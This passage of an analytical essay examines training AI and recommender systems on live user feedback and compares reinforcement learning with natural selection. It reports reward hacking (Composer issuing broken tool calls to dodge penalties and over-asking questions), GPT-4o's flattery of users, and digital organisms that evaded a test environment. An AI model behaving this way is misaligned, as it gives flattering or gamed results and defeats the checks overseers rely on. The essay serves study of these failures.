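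Cursor begins each training cycle by collecting billions of tokens from people's use of the current version of its model. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and training on these rewards adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that the new version has not become significantly worse at anything. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

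The speed helps keep the data relevant, because people are reacting to nearly the same model that the team is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. The rewards are still noisy, and the team needs large batches to see progress. One likely reason is that, as RLinf points out, live use normally gives one reply and one reaction per request. Because the user sees only one attempt at a task, Cursor cannot compare several as it does in simulation.

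Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the reward probably contained, so gains on them are better evidence that training raised the reward than that programmers got more done.

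The model also learned two unwanted habits. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. The team had been discarding any record with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them.

An invented example shows why broken calls sometimes scored better than honest attempts. Suppose a successful attempt scores +1 and a failed one −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0 because the record disappears. On a task with an 80% chance of success, an honest attempt averages +0.6, so the broken call scores worse. Broken calls could become more common without any reward of their own. As training made failed attempts less likely, everything else the model might write in that situation,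 including broken calls, became more likely, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

Jackson and colleagues fixed this habit by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples. They do not say how they noticed it.

The other habit was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so when an edit was risky, asking the user to clarify the request was safer than attempting it. This was harder to recognise as a fault, because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward formula meant that it continued to favour asking however rarely the model edited anything, and without a fix the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. The team spotted the problem through monitoring and changed the formula so that the rate stabilised.

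This behaviour could have improved one of the published results, because a model that makes only the edits it is likely to get right will have a larger share of its edits stay in the code. Nothing indicates that this explains the 2.28% gain, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits each version made.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, because the model can learn to exploit a flaw anywhere between data collection and the final reward. But they argue that live use also makes hacking easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will not be satisfied with a trick, so their reaction to each attempted hack helps expose the flaw behind it.

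The two habits only partly support this, because Composer could learn them without fooling anyone. A programmer who got a broken tool call instead of working code may well have been annoyed, but the system discarded the record, so the annoyance did not affect the reward. A programmer who got an unnecessary question had no edit to reject. In both cases the fault lay in how Cursor turned reactions into numbers, and more observant users would not have corrected it.

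The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. If it does, raising the reward improves the model by definition. Reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't match what users want.

Engineers can also see unwanted habits in a simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the model at times began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. The team monitored training for behaviour like this and added further rewards to discourage it. Live use adds measurements separate from the reward, such as how often people complain or how many edits the model makes. Comparing these with the reward can reveal problems, but only if somebody is watching them.

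Despite these problems, Cursor has continued with the method. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company uses real interactions as rewards and releases an improved version several times a day. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

### Real reactions or a model of them

Instead of waiting for users' reactions, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can score replies that no user has seen, but the assistant can learn to exploit errors in its predictions. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, compared the two approaches in live tests of its recommender. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the recommender, which works much like a language model, except that it writes a three-token code for a video instead of writing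 a sentence.

The reward from real users depended mainly on watch time. Because people spend longer on long videos, the system compared each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. It scored the top quarter of viewings in each batch as +1, scored any video the user marked with "dislike" as −1, and ignored the rest. The reward model, which combined several goals, took so much computing that Kuaishou could use it on samples for only 1% of users.

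The table gives the changes on the main Kuaishou app, compared with the previous version of the recommender.

| Measure | Learned reward model | Real user signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

Real signals did slightly better on time in the app, which Kuaishou considers the most important measure, and the reward model did much better on likes, comments and forwards. The pattern was the same on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. There, time rose by 0.213% and comments by 3.958% with real signals, while time rose by 0.163% and comments by 11.284% with the reward model.

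These results don't show whether real reactions are better or worse than predicted ones, because the two rewards also measured different things. The OneRec team attributes the pattern to that difference. A reward model that predicted only watch time might have produced results similar to those from the real signals. The team also says that using real feedback avoids reward hacking, but Composer's habits show that this claim is too strong. Watch time measured from real people is still only a proxy for what they value.

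Another of the team's experiments gives clearer evidence, because it changed only the source of the training examples and kept their total number about the same. When the model learned from reactions to videos chosen by the older recommender, comments on the main app fell by 4.982% and video views fell by 0.901%. When the data included reactions to OneRec's own choices, comments rose by 6.392% and views by 0.716%. OneRec, like Composer, learned better from reactions to its own output.

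Kuaishou then tested a larger version that used only the real signals. Over a week, time spent rose by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Lite. But in a separate test in which the new system handled every request, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7% respectively. The test replaced the whole recommender, so the reward may not be the cause.

### The update that flattered people

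In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it does not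 establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Adding a second reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.64. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The rewards are the same in both cases, and each may have looked reasonable when the designers examined it separately.

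The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

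This case challenges Cursor's argument more than either of Composer's habits does, because users' reactions did count towards the reward, and they favoured the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew. Programmers can often run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel or a career usually cannot check the answer before rating it, and an agreeable answer is pleasant to read. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead, which would bring back the problem of rewards that arrive too late.

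### What companies disclosed in 2026

Cursor's account is unusually detailed. The larger companies say more about whether they may train on conversations than about how they do it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. The same policy applies to tasks that individuals give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default.

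A company with permission to train on a conversation may use the user's reaction as a reward, but it could also use the text as an example to imitate or to find common mistakes. OpenAI does not say in its policy which of these it does or how much a rating counts. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that if a user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out.

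*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Meta's revised privacy policy covers prompts, replies and feedback given to its AI. Meta also lists people's interactions with its AI features among its sources of training data.

The distinction between memory and training matters more for personal agents, because they see far more of a person's life. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says its agent, released in September, learns from conversations and becomes more useful over time. Its examples involve memory, such as recalling friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations, and users can tell Muse to forget particular things. Separately, Meta lets users opt out of having their interactions train its models, which implies that it may otherwise train on them, but the announcement does not mention using people's reactions as rewards.

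OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, all run on the same existing model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Each has its own cloud computer. Since all Dots share the same weights, any difference in behaviour between two people's Dots probably comes from their different notes, files and instructions.

Memory and training also have separate user settings, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, although a temporary chat avoids both. Deleting a stored note can stop it from affecting later replies. Opting out of training keeps new conversations out of the training data but, as Notebookcheck points out, does not remove old ones.

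## How close is the comparison with evolution?

Composer's broken tool calls became more common because training did not penalise them, although no engineer at Cursor intended this. Biologists explain the spread of antibiotic resistance in a similar way: variants that do better in their environment become more common. People have compared trial-and-error learning with natural selection for more than a century, and the correspondence has been proved mathematically for one simple learning rule. Most systems that learn from users resemble natural selection less closely.

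### From puzzle boxes to selection by consequences

The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how cats learn to escape from boxes, for example by turning a button that opens the door. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he proposed the law of effect. If a response to a situation brings an animal satisfaction, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat the response when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. In reinforcement-learning terms, the situation is the context, the response is the action, the satisfaction is the reward, and the strengths of the connections make up the policy.

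Thorndike also recognised that late rewards make learning harder. He imagined four boxes whose doors opened 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds after the cat turned the button. He expected a cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last.

He begins his chapter by claiming that behaviour is predictable. He argued that an animal that responds differently to the same situation must have changed, and he rejected the idea that a baby's first movements are random. But he thought his laws were good only for rough forecasts, partly because an observer has to watch an animal to find out what satisfies it. Satisfying things are often good for the animal, as food is when it is hungry, but people also enjoy overeating and getting drunk. A designer who rewards an agent for clicks has both problems, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what people will click on, and a click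 is only a proxy for what is good for them.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell applied a similar idea to creative thought. He proposed that it works by blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. Later researchers developed this into a general theory of creativity, according to *Creativity as cognitive selection* (Simonton, 2001).

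The theory was still in dispute half a century later, partly because neither side had properly defined "blind". Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness and how much the thinker already knew about that usefulness. By this standard, the random choices of an epsilon-greedy agent are blind, because they ignore everything the agent has learned. Thompson sampling is only partly blind, because its random choices depend on the evidence so far.

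B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour, treated learning and evolution as examples of the same kind of causation. *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984; first published in 1981) distinguishes three forms of it, which are natural selection, the reinforcement of an individual's behaviour, and the evolution of cultures. Skinner wrote that this kind of causation is "found only in living things, or in machines made by living things", a description that could include a bandit. He also pointed out that behaviour produced by natural selection worked well only in conditions like those that had selected it, a weakness that a learned policy shares.

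In the usual comparison with evolution, exploration corresponds to variation, reward to selection, and the stored policy to inheritance, because it carries the results forward. At Target, for example, an uncertainty bonus puts a rarely shown carousel on some pages, clicks raise its score, and the next day's pages start from the updated weights. But the comparison does not provide a way to predict how fast a rewarded action will spread.

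### The exact result

In 1973 the economist John G. Cross published a learning rule that does. Suppose an agent chooses each action *a* with probability xₐ. It takes action *k* and receives a payoff *u* between 0 and 1. It then changes all its probabilities:

x_k ← x_k + αu(1 − x_k)

xₐ ← xₐ − αu xₐ for every other action *a*

where α is the step size. The probability of the chosen action moves part of the way towards 1, and the others shrink in proportion. A payoff of 0 changes nothing. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describe this rule as the ancestor of the gradient bandit, the simplest policy-gradient method.

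To find the average effect of one step on action *a*, let uₐ be that action's average payoff. With probability xₐ the agent takes *a*, and the probability of *a* rises by αuₐ(1 − xₐ) on average. With probability x_k it takes another action *k*, and the probability of *a* falls by αu_k xₐ on average. Adding up the cases gives

E[Δxₐ] = xₐ αuₐ(1 − xₐ) − Σ_{k≠a} x_k αu_k xₐ

= αxₐ(uₐ − Σ_k x_k u_k)

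= αxₐ(uₐ − ū)

where ū is the average payoff of the whole policy. Apart from the step size, this is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

dxₐ/dt = xₐ(uₐ − ū)

There, xₐ is the share of type *a* in a population, uₐ is the fitness of that type, and ū is the average fitness of the population. Types fitter than average grow, and the others shrink.

Suppose users tap message A 40% of the time and message B 30% of the time. The agent initially sends each with probability 0.5, a tap gives a reward of 1, and α is 0.1. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the agent sends A and gets a tap, which raises A's probability to 0.55. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, it sends B and gets a tap, which lowers A's probability to 0.45. Without a tap, the probabilities stay the same. The average change in A's probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The formula also gives 0.1 ×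 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.35) = 0.0025.

The agent's action probabilities can be treated as shares of a population, although the agent doesn't contain one. A 55% chance of choosing action A corresponds to a population in which 55% of individuals are type A, so a random pick has the same chance of being type A. Soma and colleagues show that the probabilities and the shares also change in the same way if the population is very large and its members imitate successful ones. Each member picks another at random and adopts its type with a probability equal to the other's payoff.

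Suppose 1,000 people are split evenly between A and B, with the same payoffs of 0.4 and 0.3. On average, 500 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 100 people switch from B to A, and 500 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 75 switch from A to B. A's share rises by 25 in 1,000, or 0.025. This is ten times the agent's average step, because the agent's step size was 0.1.

### Small steps and short horizons

The formula gives an average, and a single learner may differ greatly from it. In the example, one step moves the probability of A to 0.55 or 0.45, or leaves it at 0.5, but never moves it to the average of 0.5025. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed when a single learner still follows the equation.

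Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states their theorem using a time scale in which one unit of time represents 1/α decisions. As α shrinks to zero, the random path of a Cross learner converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite period. The theorem also covers several learners whose payoffs depend on one another's actions.

In the two-message example, the equation predicts that A's probability will rise from 0.5 to 0.525 in one unit of time. If α is 0.1, that unit is ten decisions, and a typical learner will end up about 0.09 above or below the prediction. If α is 0.001, the unit is 1,000 decisions, and the typical error is about 0.009, because many small random steps largely cancel out.

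Small steps also make learning slow. With α at 0.001, the agent would need about 22,000 decisions to raise A's probability to 90%. After the 450 decisions that a HeartSteps user could provide, the probability would be about 51%. Such small steps could work for a system that pools data on the scale of PEARL, with about 204,000 messages, but not for a separate learner for each person.

The comparison also holds only over a finite stretch of time. If α stays fixed, a Cross learner eventually settles on one action, possibly the wrong one, and stops trying the others. With α at 1, the first tap raises that message's probability to 1, so the agent gets stuck on B 43% of the time. With α at 0.1, the chance of ending up on B is roughly 6%. Ianni (2011) notes that players who use Cross's rule may fail to learn the equilibrium action even when every other action has a lower payoff.

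A similar effect in biology is genetic drift, in which a small population loses a useful variant by chance. Soma and colleagues compare a large step size to a small population. They simulated honeybee swarms choosing among ten nest sites in a simplified model where bees copy the site they see advertised. With 500 scouts, the swarm closely followed a version of the replicator equation and found the best site, but swarms with too few scouts often settled on a worse one.

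Börgers and Sarin also found that the match with evolution holds only if the learning model meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the model also produces probability matching, in which a learner chooses actions roughly in proportion to how often they succeed instead of settling on the best one.

### Which systems follow the equation?

Few deployed systems use Cross's rule, but some use related methods. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the basic policy gradient changes each preference by π(a)(q(a) − J), the same expression as in the replicator equation. But these changes apply to the preferences, which the agent then converts into probabilities with the softmax formula.

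The conversion makes a large difference to rare actions. Suppose the reward for action A is Δ higher than for action B, and the agent chooses A with probability *x*. The replicator equation increases *x* at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)Δ, while the policy gradient increases it at 2*x*²(1 − *x*)²Δ. The policy gradient is half as fast when *x* is 50% and about fifty times slower when *x* is 1%. A rare action with a higher reward than the usual one therefore spreads much more slowly at first than it would in the evolutionary model.

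Other learning rules change the equation itself. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, consider agents that add up each action's payoffs over time. If the agents convert these totals into probabilities with softmax, their behaviour follows the replicator equation in continuous time. With another standard conversion, the probability of an action that is always worse than some alternative reaches zero in finite time, whereas with softmax it only approaches zero.

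According to Garrido-Merchán, the equation for an agent that combines Q-learning with softmax has an extra term that acts like mutation. This holds exactly for a version that updates all the action values together, and only approximately for ordinary Q-learning. Reward pushes the agent towards the better action, while the extra term pushes it towards trying all actions equally. With an η of 10, the two forces balance when the agent sends A 73% of the time, so more data would not make the choice more certain.

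HeartSteps and Target do not follow the replicator equation even approximately. In that equation, an action's growth depends only on its payoff, the average payoff and its current share. In HeartSteps, the probability of sending a suggestion could more than double because the estimate of its benefit had become more certain, even though the estimate itself stayed the same. Natural selection has no equivalent, since a gene's spread does not depend on how precisely its fitness has been measured.

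Two processes that share the same equation in the limit can also behave differently at ordinary step sizes. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared a biological model, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*. All three lead to the replicator equation as their steps shrink, but with larger steps they can behave very differently, even in games with two players and two actions.

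The equation also implies that an action that has become rare will return slowly. Suppose A's reward has been 0.1 higher than B's for long enough to raise A's probability from 50% to 99.9%, which takes about 69 units of time. If users' tastes then reverse, B will need another 69 units to get back to 50%. A rule that never let B fall below 20% would cut this to about 14. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) reports a related problem in a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 steps. Learners based on the replicator equation adjusted much more slowly after each change than learners based on a different evolutionary model. In HeartSteps, the limits on the sending probability protect against this kind of delay.

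### Where the comparison fails

In standard evolutionary theory, selection determines which mutations spread but does not steer new mutations towards what the organism needs. A policy gradient combines variation and selection, because reward changes the weights that produce the next attempt. For example, when OpenAI rewarded goblin metaphors in one personality, it changed what ChatGPT was likely to write in others. The contrast is not absolute, since a mutation's effect also depends on the genes that earlier selection has left in place.

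Learning can also take account of distant rewards. Natural selection cannot favour a harmful trait on the basis that it will be useful ten generations later. A Q-learning system can take an unrewarding step now to get a later reward, as with the robot in the long hallway. Thorndike's learner, like natural selection, could not do this. Hearst explains that animals in Thorndike's theory did not come to expect anything, but only became more or less inclined to respond in a certain way. Q-learning still gets its estimates from past experience, so it cannot predict a reward unlike any it has received.

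The designers of a learning system can change what counts as success or go back to an earlier version. Cursor rewrote its reward formula when Composer was becoming too reluctant to edit code, and OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. Natural selection has no designer who could do either. Dog breeding is a closer comparison, because a breeder chooses which dogs will have puppies and can change the criteria.

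A single learning agent is also not literally a population, because it changes its own policy. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that evolutionary theory usually describes organisms that do not learn, and that types become more or less common because individuals reproduce and die.

Gabora (2013) made a similar objection to Campbell's theory, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch affected how Picasso judged the next, so the sketches could not compete with one another like members of the same generation. The objection does not apply to a bandit that always counts a tap as 1, but it does if seeing one message changes how a user judges the next. Composer's simulated training, which compares several attempts at the same task, is closer to selection within a generation.

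### An objection to both theories

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, accept the comparison and use it to attack both Skinner's theory of learning and Darwin's theory of natural selection. They argue that the two theories are nearly identical, since each consists of a random generator of traits and a filter. In both, only events that actually happen can have an effect. But people also respond to events they only imagine. Someone may decide not to cheat on their taxes after thinking about prison, without having been there. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude from this that Skinner's theory is false.

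They consider Darwin's theory "empty". Skinner at least stated laws about which behaviours reward would strengthen, but they see no comparable account of how natural selection determines which traits survive.

The first objection is about animals and people. It is weaker when applied to a bandit, because engineers built the bandit as a generator and a filter. A bandit is also limited to actual events, as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini describe. A language model that writes a plan before acting is less limited, because the plan can include consequences that have never occurred.

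The philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) offers one answer to the second objection. Sober describes a toy containing balls of several sizes and colours, with layers of holes that let only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Painting some small balls red would show this, because they would still fall through. Biologists can often run a similar test by changing one trait while keeping others fixed and measuring the effect on survival.

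The objection still raises a practical problem for anyone trying to predict a learning system. Engineers know the reward formula, but they cannot tell from the formula alone which feature of a behaviour earned the reward. For example, the rise in the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code could have more than one cause. Finding the cause requires an experiment like painting the balls.

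### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and replaying it. He expected a very different result each time, probably without humans. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same solutions. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately.

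The biologist Richard Lenski began a small version of this experiment in 1988, with twelve almost genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a limited supply of glucose, where the bacteria go through six to seven generations. The researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations and can revive it later.

Fitness rose in all twelve populations. After 20,000 generations, they grew on average about 70% faster than their common ancestor. The cells also became larger in every population.

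The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations could use it. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved the ability, and it grew much larger.

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski replayed the population's evolution from frozen samples. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve citrate use again. They concluded that an earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made it possible for citrate use to evolve later.

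The ability was so rare because of the growth conditions as well as the bacteria's history. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew bacteria in conditions that favoured citrate use much more directly. Some acquired the ability within 12 to 100 generations, which took weeks at most, compared with about 15 years in the earlier experiment.

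The replicator equation helps to explain why overall fitness is easier to predict than a particular ability. If each type's payoff is fixed, the average payoff changes at the rate

dū/dt = Σₐ uₐxₐ(uₐ − ū) = variance of the payoffs

A variance is never negative, so the average can only rise or stay level. An observer can predict this without knowing which type has the highest payoff. To predict which type will take over, the observer has to know the payoffs, which the designers of a personalisation system usually have to learn from users. The equation also includes only the types already present, so it cannot predict the arrival of a new one, such as bacteria that can use citrate.

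Even the rise in the average depends on fixed payoffs. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of animals that either fight over food, as "hawks", or share it, as "doves". An all-dove population has an average payoff of 1. A few hawks can invade it because they take food from the doves, and they spread until they make up half the population. By then the average has fallen to 0.5.

An action's payoff can also fall as the action becomes more common. Soma and colleagues simulated foragers choosing between two equally good sites, where crowding reduced the payoff four times as much at one site as at the other. About 80% of the foragers ended up at the site less affected by crowding, a split at which both sites gave the same payoff. If users tire of a message as they receive it more often, an agent might likewise settle on a mixture of messages.

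How closely the citrate story applies to a learning system depends on whether its possible actions are listed in advance. PEARL's agent chose among twelve kinds of message, so its designers knew everything it might send. A language model has no such list, so one training run may sample a rare strategy and make it common while another never samples it. Researchers can easily repeat a simulated bandit thousands of times, but Cursor's account of Composer does not show whether a second training run would have produced the same broken tool calls.

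### Surprises in artificial evolution

Computer scientists have also run evolution in software, where they can define fitness themselves, and the results still often surprise them. Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

In one experiment, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving quickly. Some became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed without walking. In another, a program called GenProg was used to repair software that was meant to sort lists of numbers. The test checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list.

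Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The population still came to reproduce faster, because organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's inputs. They passed the test and then reproduced quickly outside it.

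In each of these results, the system exploited a difference between what the programmer measured and what the programmer wanted. The collection shows that knowing the exact measure of success may not be enough to predict how a system will achieve it. It does not show how often this happens, because people remember and report the strangest results.

Lessons from these cases apply more directly than lessons from bacteria to systems that learn from users. An agent can exploit a faulty measure without genes or offspring, as long as it has a wide enough choice of actions and a process that makes high-scoring ones more likely. Composer had both. The replicator equation applies only to certain learning rules that take small steps, and is a rough guide to most deployed systems. Lenski's results are a reason to suspect that open-ended learners will sometimes develop abilities that depend on the accidents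 of one training run, but the results cannot show how often.

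## Does random exploration make the learned behaviour unpredictable?

The usual argument for unpredictability is that the agent picks some of its actions at random and receives rewards only for the actions it picks. Early rewards affect which actions it favours next, so a few lucky taps in the first week can lead it to send more of the same message, collect more taps and favour that message even more. Small accidents would then grow into large differences, much as an early mutation allowed only one of Lenski's twelve populations to evolve citrate use.

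A team that runs the same program twice on similar users can end up with two different policies. The agent's random choices are only one of the causes, and in some cases more exploration makes the outcome easier to predict.

### A trial with two possible results

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest formal support for the argument. It describes a hypothetical trial in which an app decides twice, for each user, whether to send a message. Without a message, the reward averages 0. The first message doesn't change that average, but the second lowers it by 0.25, as if people had grown tired of the app. Every reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

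At the first step, the app sends the message to each user with probability 0.5. It then pools everyone's data, compares the average reward with and without a message, and uses the epsilon-greedy rule for the second decision. With ε at 0.1, it sends the second message to 95% of users if the people who got the first one did better, and to 5% if they did worse.

Because the first message does nothing, the people who received it do better in half of all trials, purely by luck. In those trials, the average reward over the two decisions is

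½ × (0 − 0.25 × 0.95) ≈ −0.119

In the other half, it is

½ × (0 − 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ −0.006

Adding users does not bring the two results together. With 100,000 users, the two averages typically differ by only about 0.006, but the epsilon-greedy rule depends only on which average is higher, and each is still equally likely to be the higher one. The reward averages −0.0625 over many trials, but no large trial would come close to that figure. A research team that ran one trial would see one of the two results and have no sign that the other was just as likely.

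Thompson sampling spreads the results over a range instead of splitting them into two groups. It sends the second message with a probability equal to the probability, given the data, that messages help. Adding users shrinks both the agent's uncertainty and the gap between the averages at the same rate, so the ratio of the two stays just as variable. The probability of sending the second message is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average reward anywhere between −0.125 and 0.

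In both cases, the agent makes a sharp choice between nearly equal options, so a tiny difference in the data can change the policy greatly.

The example does not depend on random exploration. If the app instead sent the first message to every second person on a list, users' rewards would still vary, the two averages would still differ by luck, and the app would still favour the message in half of the trials. More exploration at the second step would make the trials more alike. The gap between the two possible results is 0.125 × (1 − ε), which is 0.1125 when ε is 0.1 and 0.0625 when ε is 0.5. If the app made the second decision entirely at random, there would be no gap.

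Exact ties are also unusual. If the first message raised the reward by 0.05, an app with 100,000 users would almost never rank the two options wrongly. With 1,000 users it would rank them wrongly in about 21% of trials, and with 100 users in about 40%. Health trials are often small (the second HeartSteps trial had 59 people), so with an effect of this size the ranking could easily be close to chance, as it would be in a tie.

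An agent whose model is too simple can also rate two actions as equally good when they are not. In a second example from Zhang and colleagues, an action helps when a context variable is near 0 or 1 and does harm when it is near the middle. The agent fits a straight line to this effect, and the best straight line is flat at zero. In any one trial, chance tilts the fitted line one way or the other, and an epsilon-greedy agent usually chooses whichever action the line favours. Simulated trials with a million people varied almost as much as trials with 100,000. Analysts who fitted the same kind of line afterwards could find a positive coefficient in one trial and a negative one in the next.

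### When the dice do all the work

In one case, the agent's own random choices are the only source of variation. Imagine that users tap every message, whether it is A or B, so that their reactions never vary. If Thompson sampling starts with a uniform prior, its probability of sending A after n_A sends of A and n_B sends of B is

P(A) = (n_A + 1) / (n_A + n_B + 2)

The agent is equally likely to send A or B first. If it sends A, the chance of A next time is 2/3, and after two As it is 3/4. Each time the agent sends a message, it becomes more likely to send that message again. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) proved in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* that after *n* messages the number of As is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *n*. The agent may therefore send almost only A in one run and almost only B in another.

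This is the kind of growth that the usual argument describes. It doesn't reduce the reward, because both messages are equally good, but it would matter if users later tired of one of them. The growth also depends on how users react. If nobody ever taps, each ignored message makes its own repetition less likely, and the shares settle at half and half. For tap rates strictly between 0 and 100%, Kalvit and Zeevi's simulations suggest that Thompson sampling's shares remain unpredictable. An upper confidence bound rule splits its choices evenly between tied actions in the long run, whatever the tap rate.

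### Rules that learn the same policy twice

Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm replicable if two independent runs, on different users from the same population, produce nearly the same policy. To state this exactly, let π and π′ be the policies that the two runs have learned by the same decision time, and let *n* be the number of users in each run. For any tolerance δ, however small, the definition requires

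P(max |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)| > δ) → 0 as n → ∞

where the maximum is over all contexts *s* and actions *a*. The requirement applies to the least favourable population under consideration as well as to typical ones. It therefore excludes algorithms that agree with themselves only when one action is clearly better.

Softmax meets the definition if η, the number that controls how strongly it favours the higher estimate, stays fixed. A small difference in the estimates then always produces a small difference in the probabilities. In the two-step trial with 100,000 users and an η of 10, a typical gap of 0.006 moves the chance of sending the second message from 50% to 51.6% or 48.4%. With more users, it moves even less. But if the designer keeps raising η as data accumulate, softmax turns into a sharp choice and can lose this property. (Zhang and colleagues describe the same setting by its temperature,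 which is 1/η.)

Limiting the probabilities is not enough to make the learned behaviour predictable. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 keeps the chance of a message between 5% and 95%, but the trials still split into two groups. Some recent health trials, including those of the toothbrushing app Oralytics, use a version of Thompson sampling modified to be replicable.

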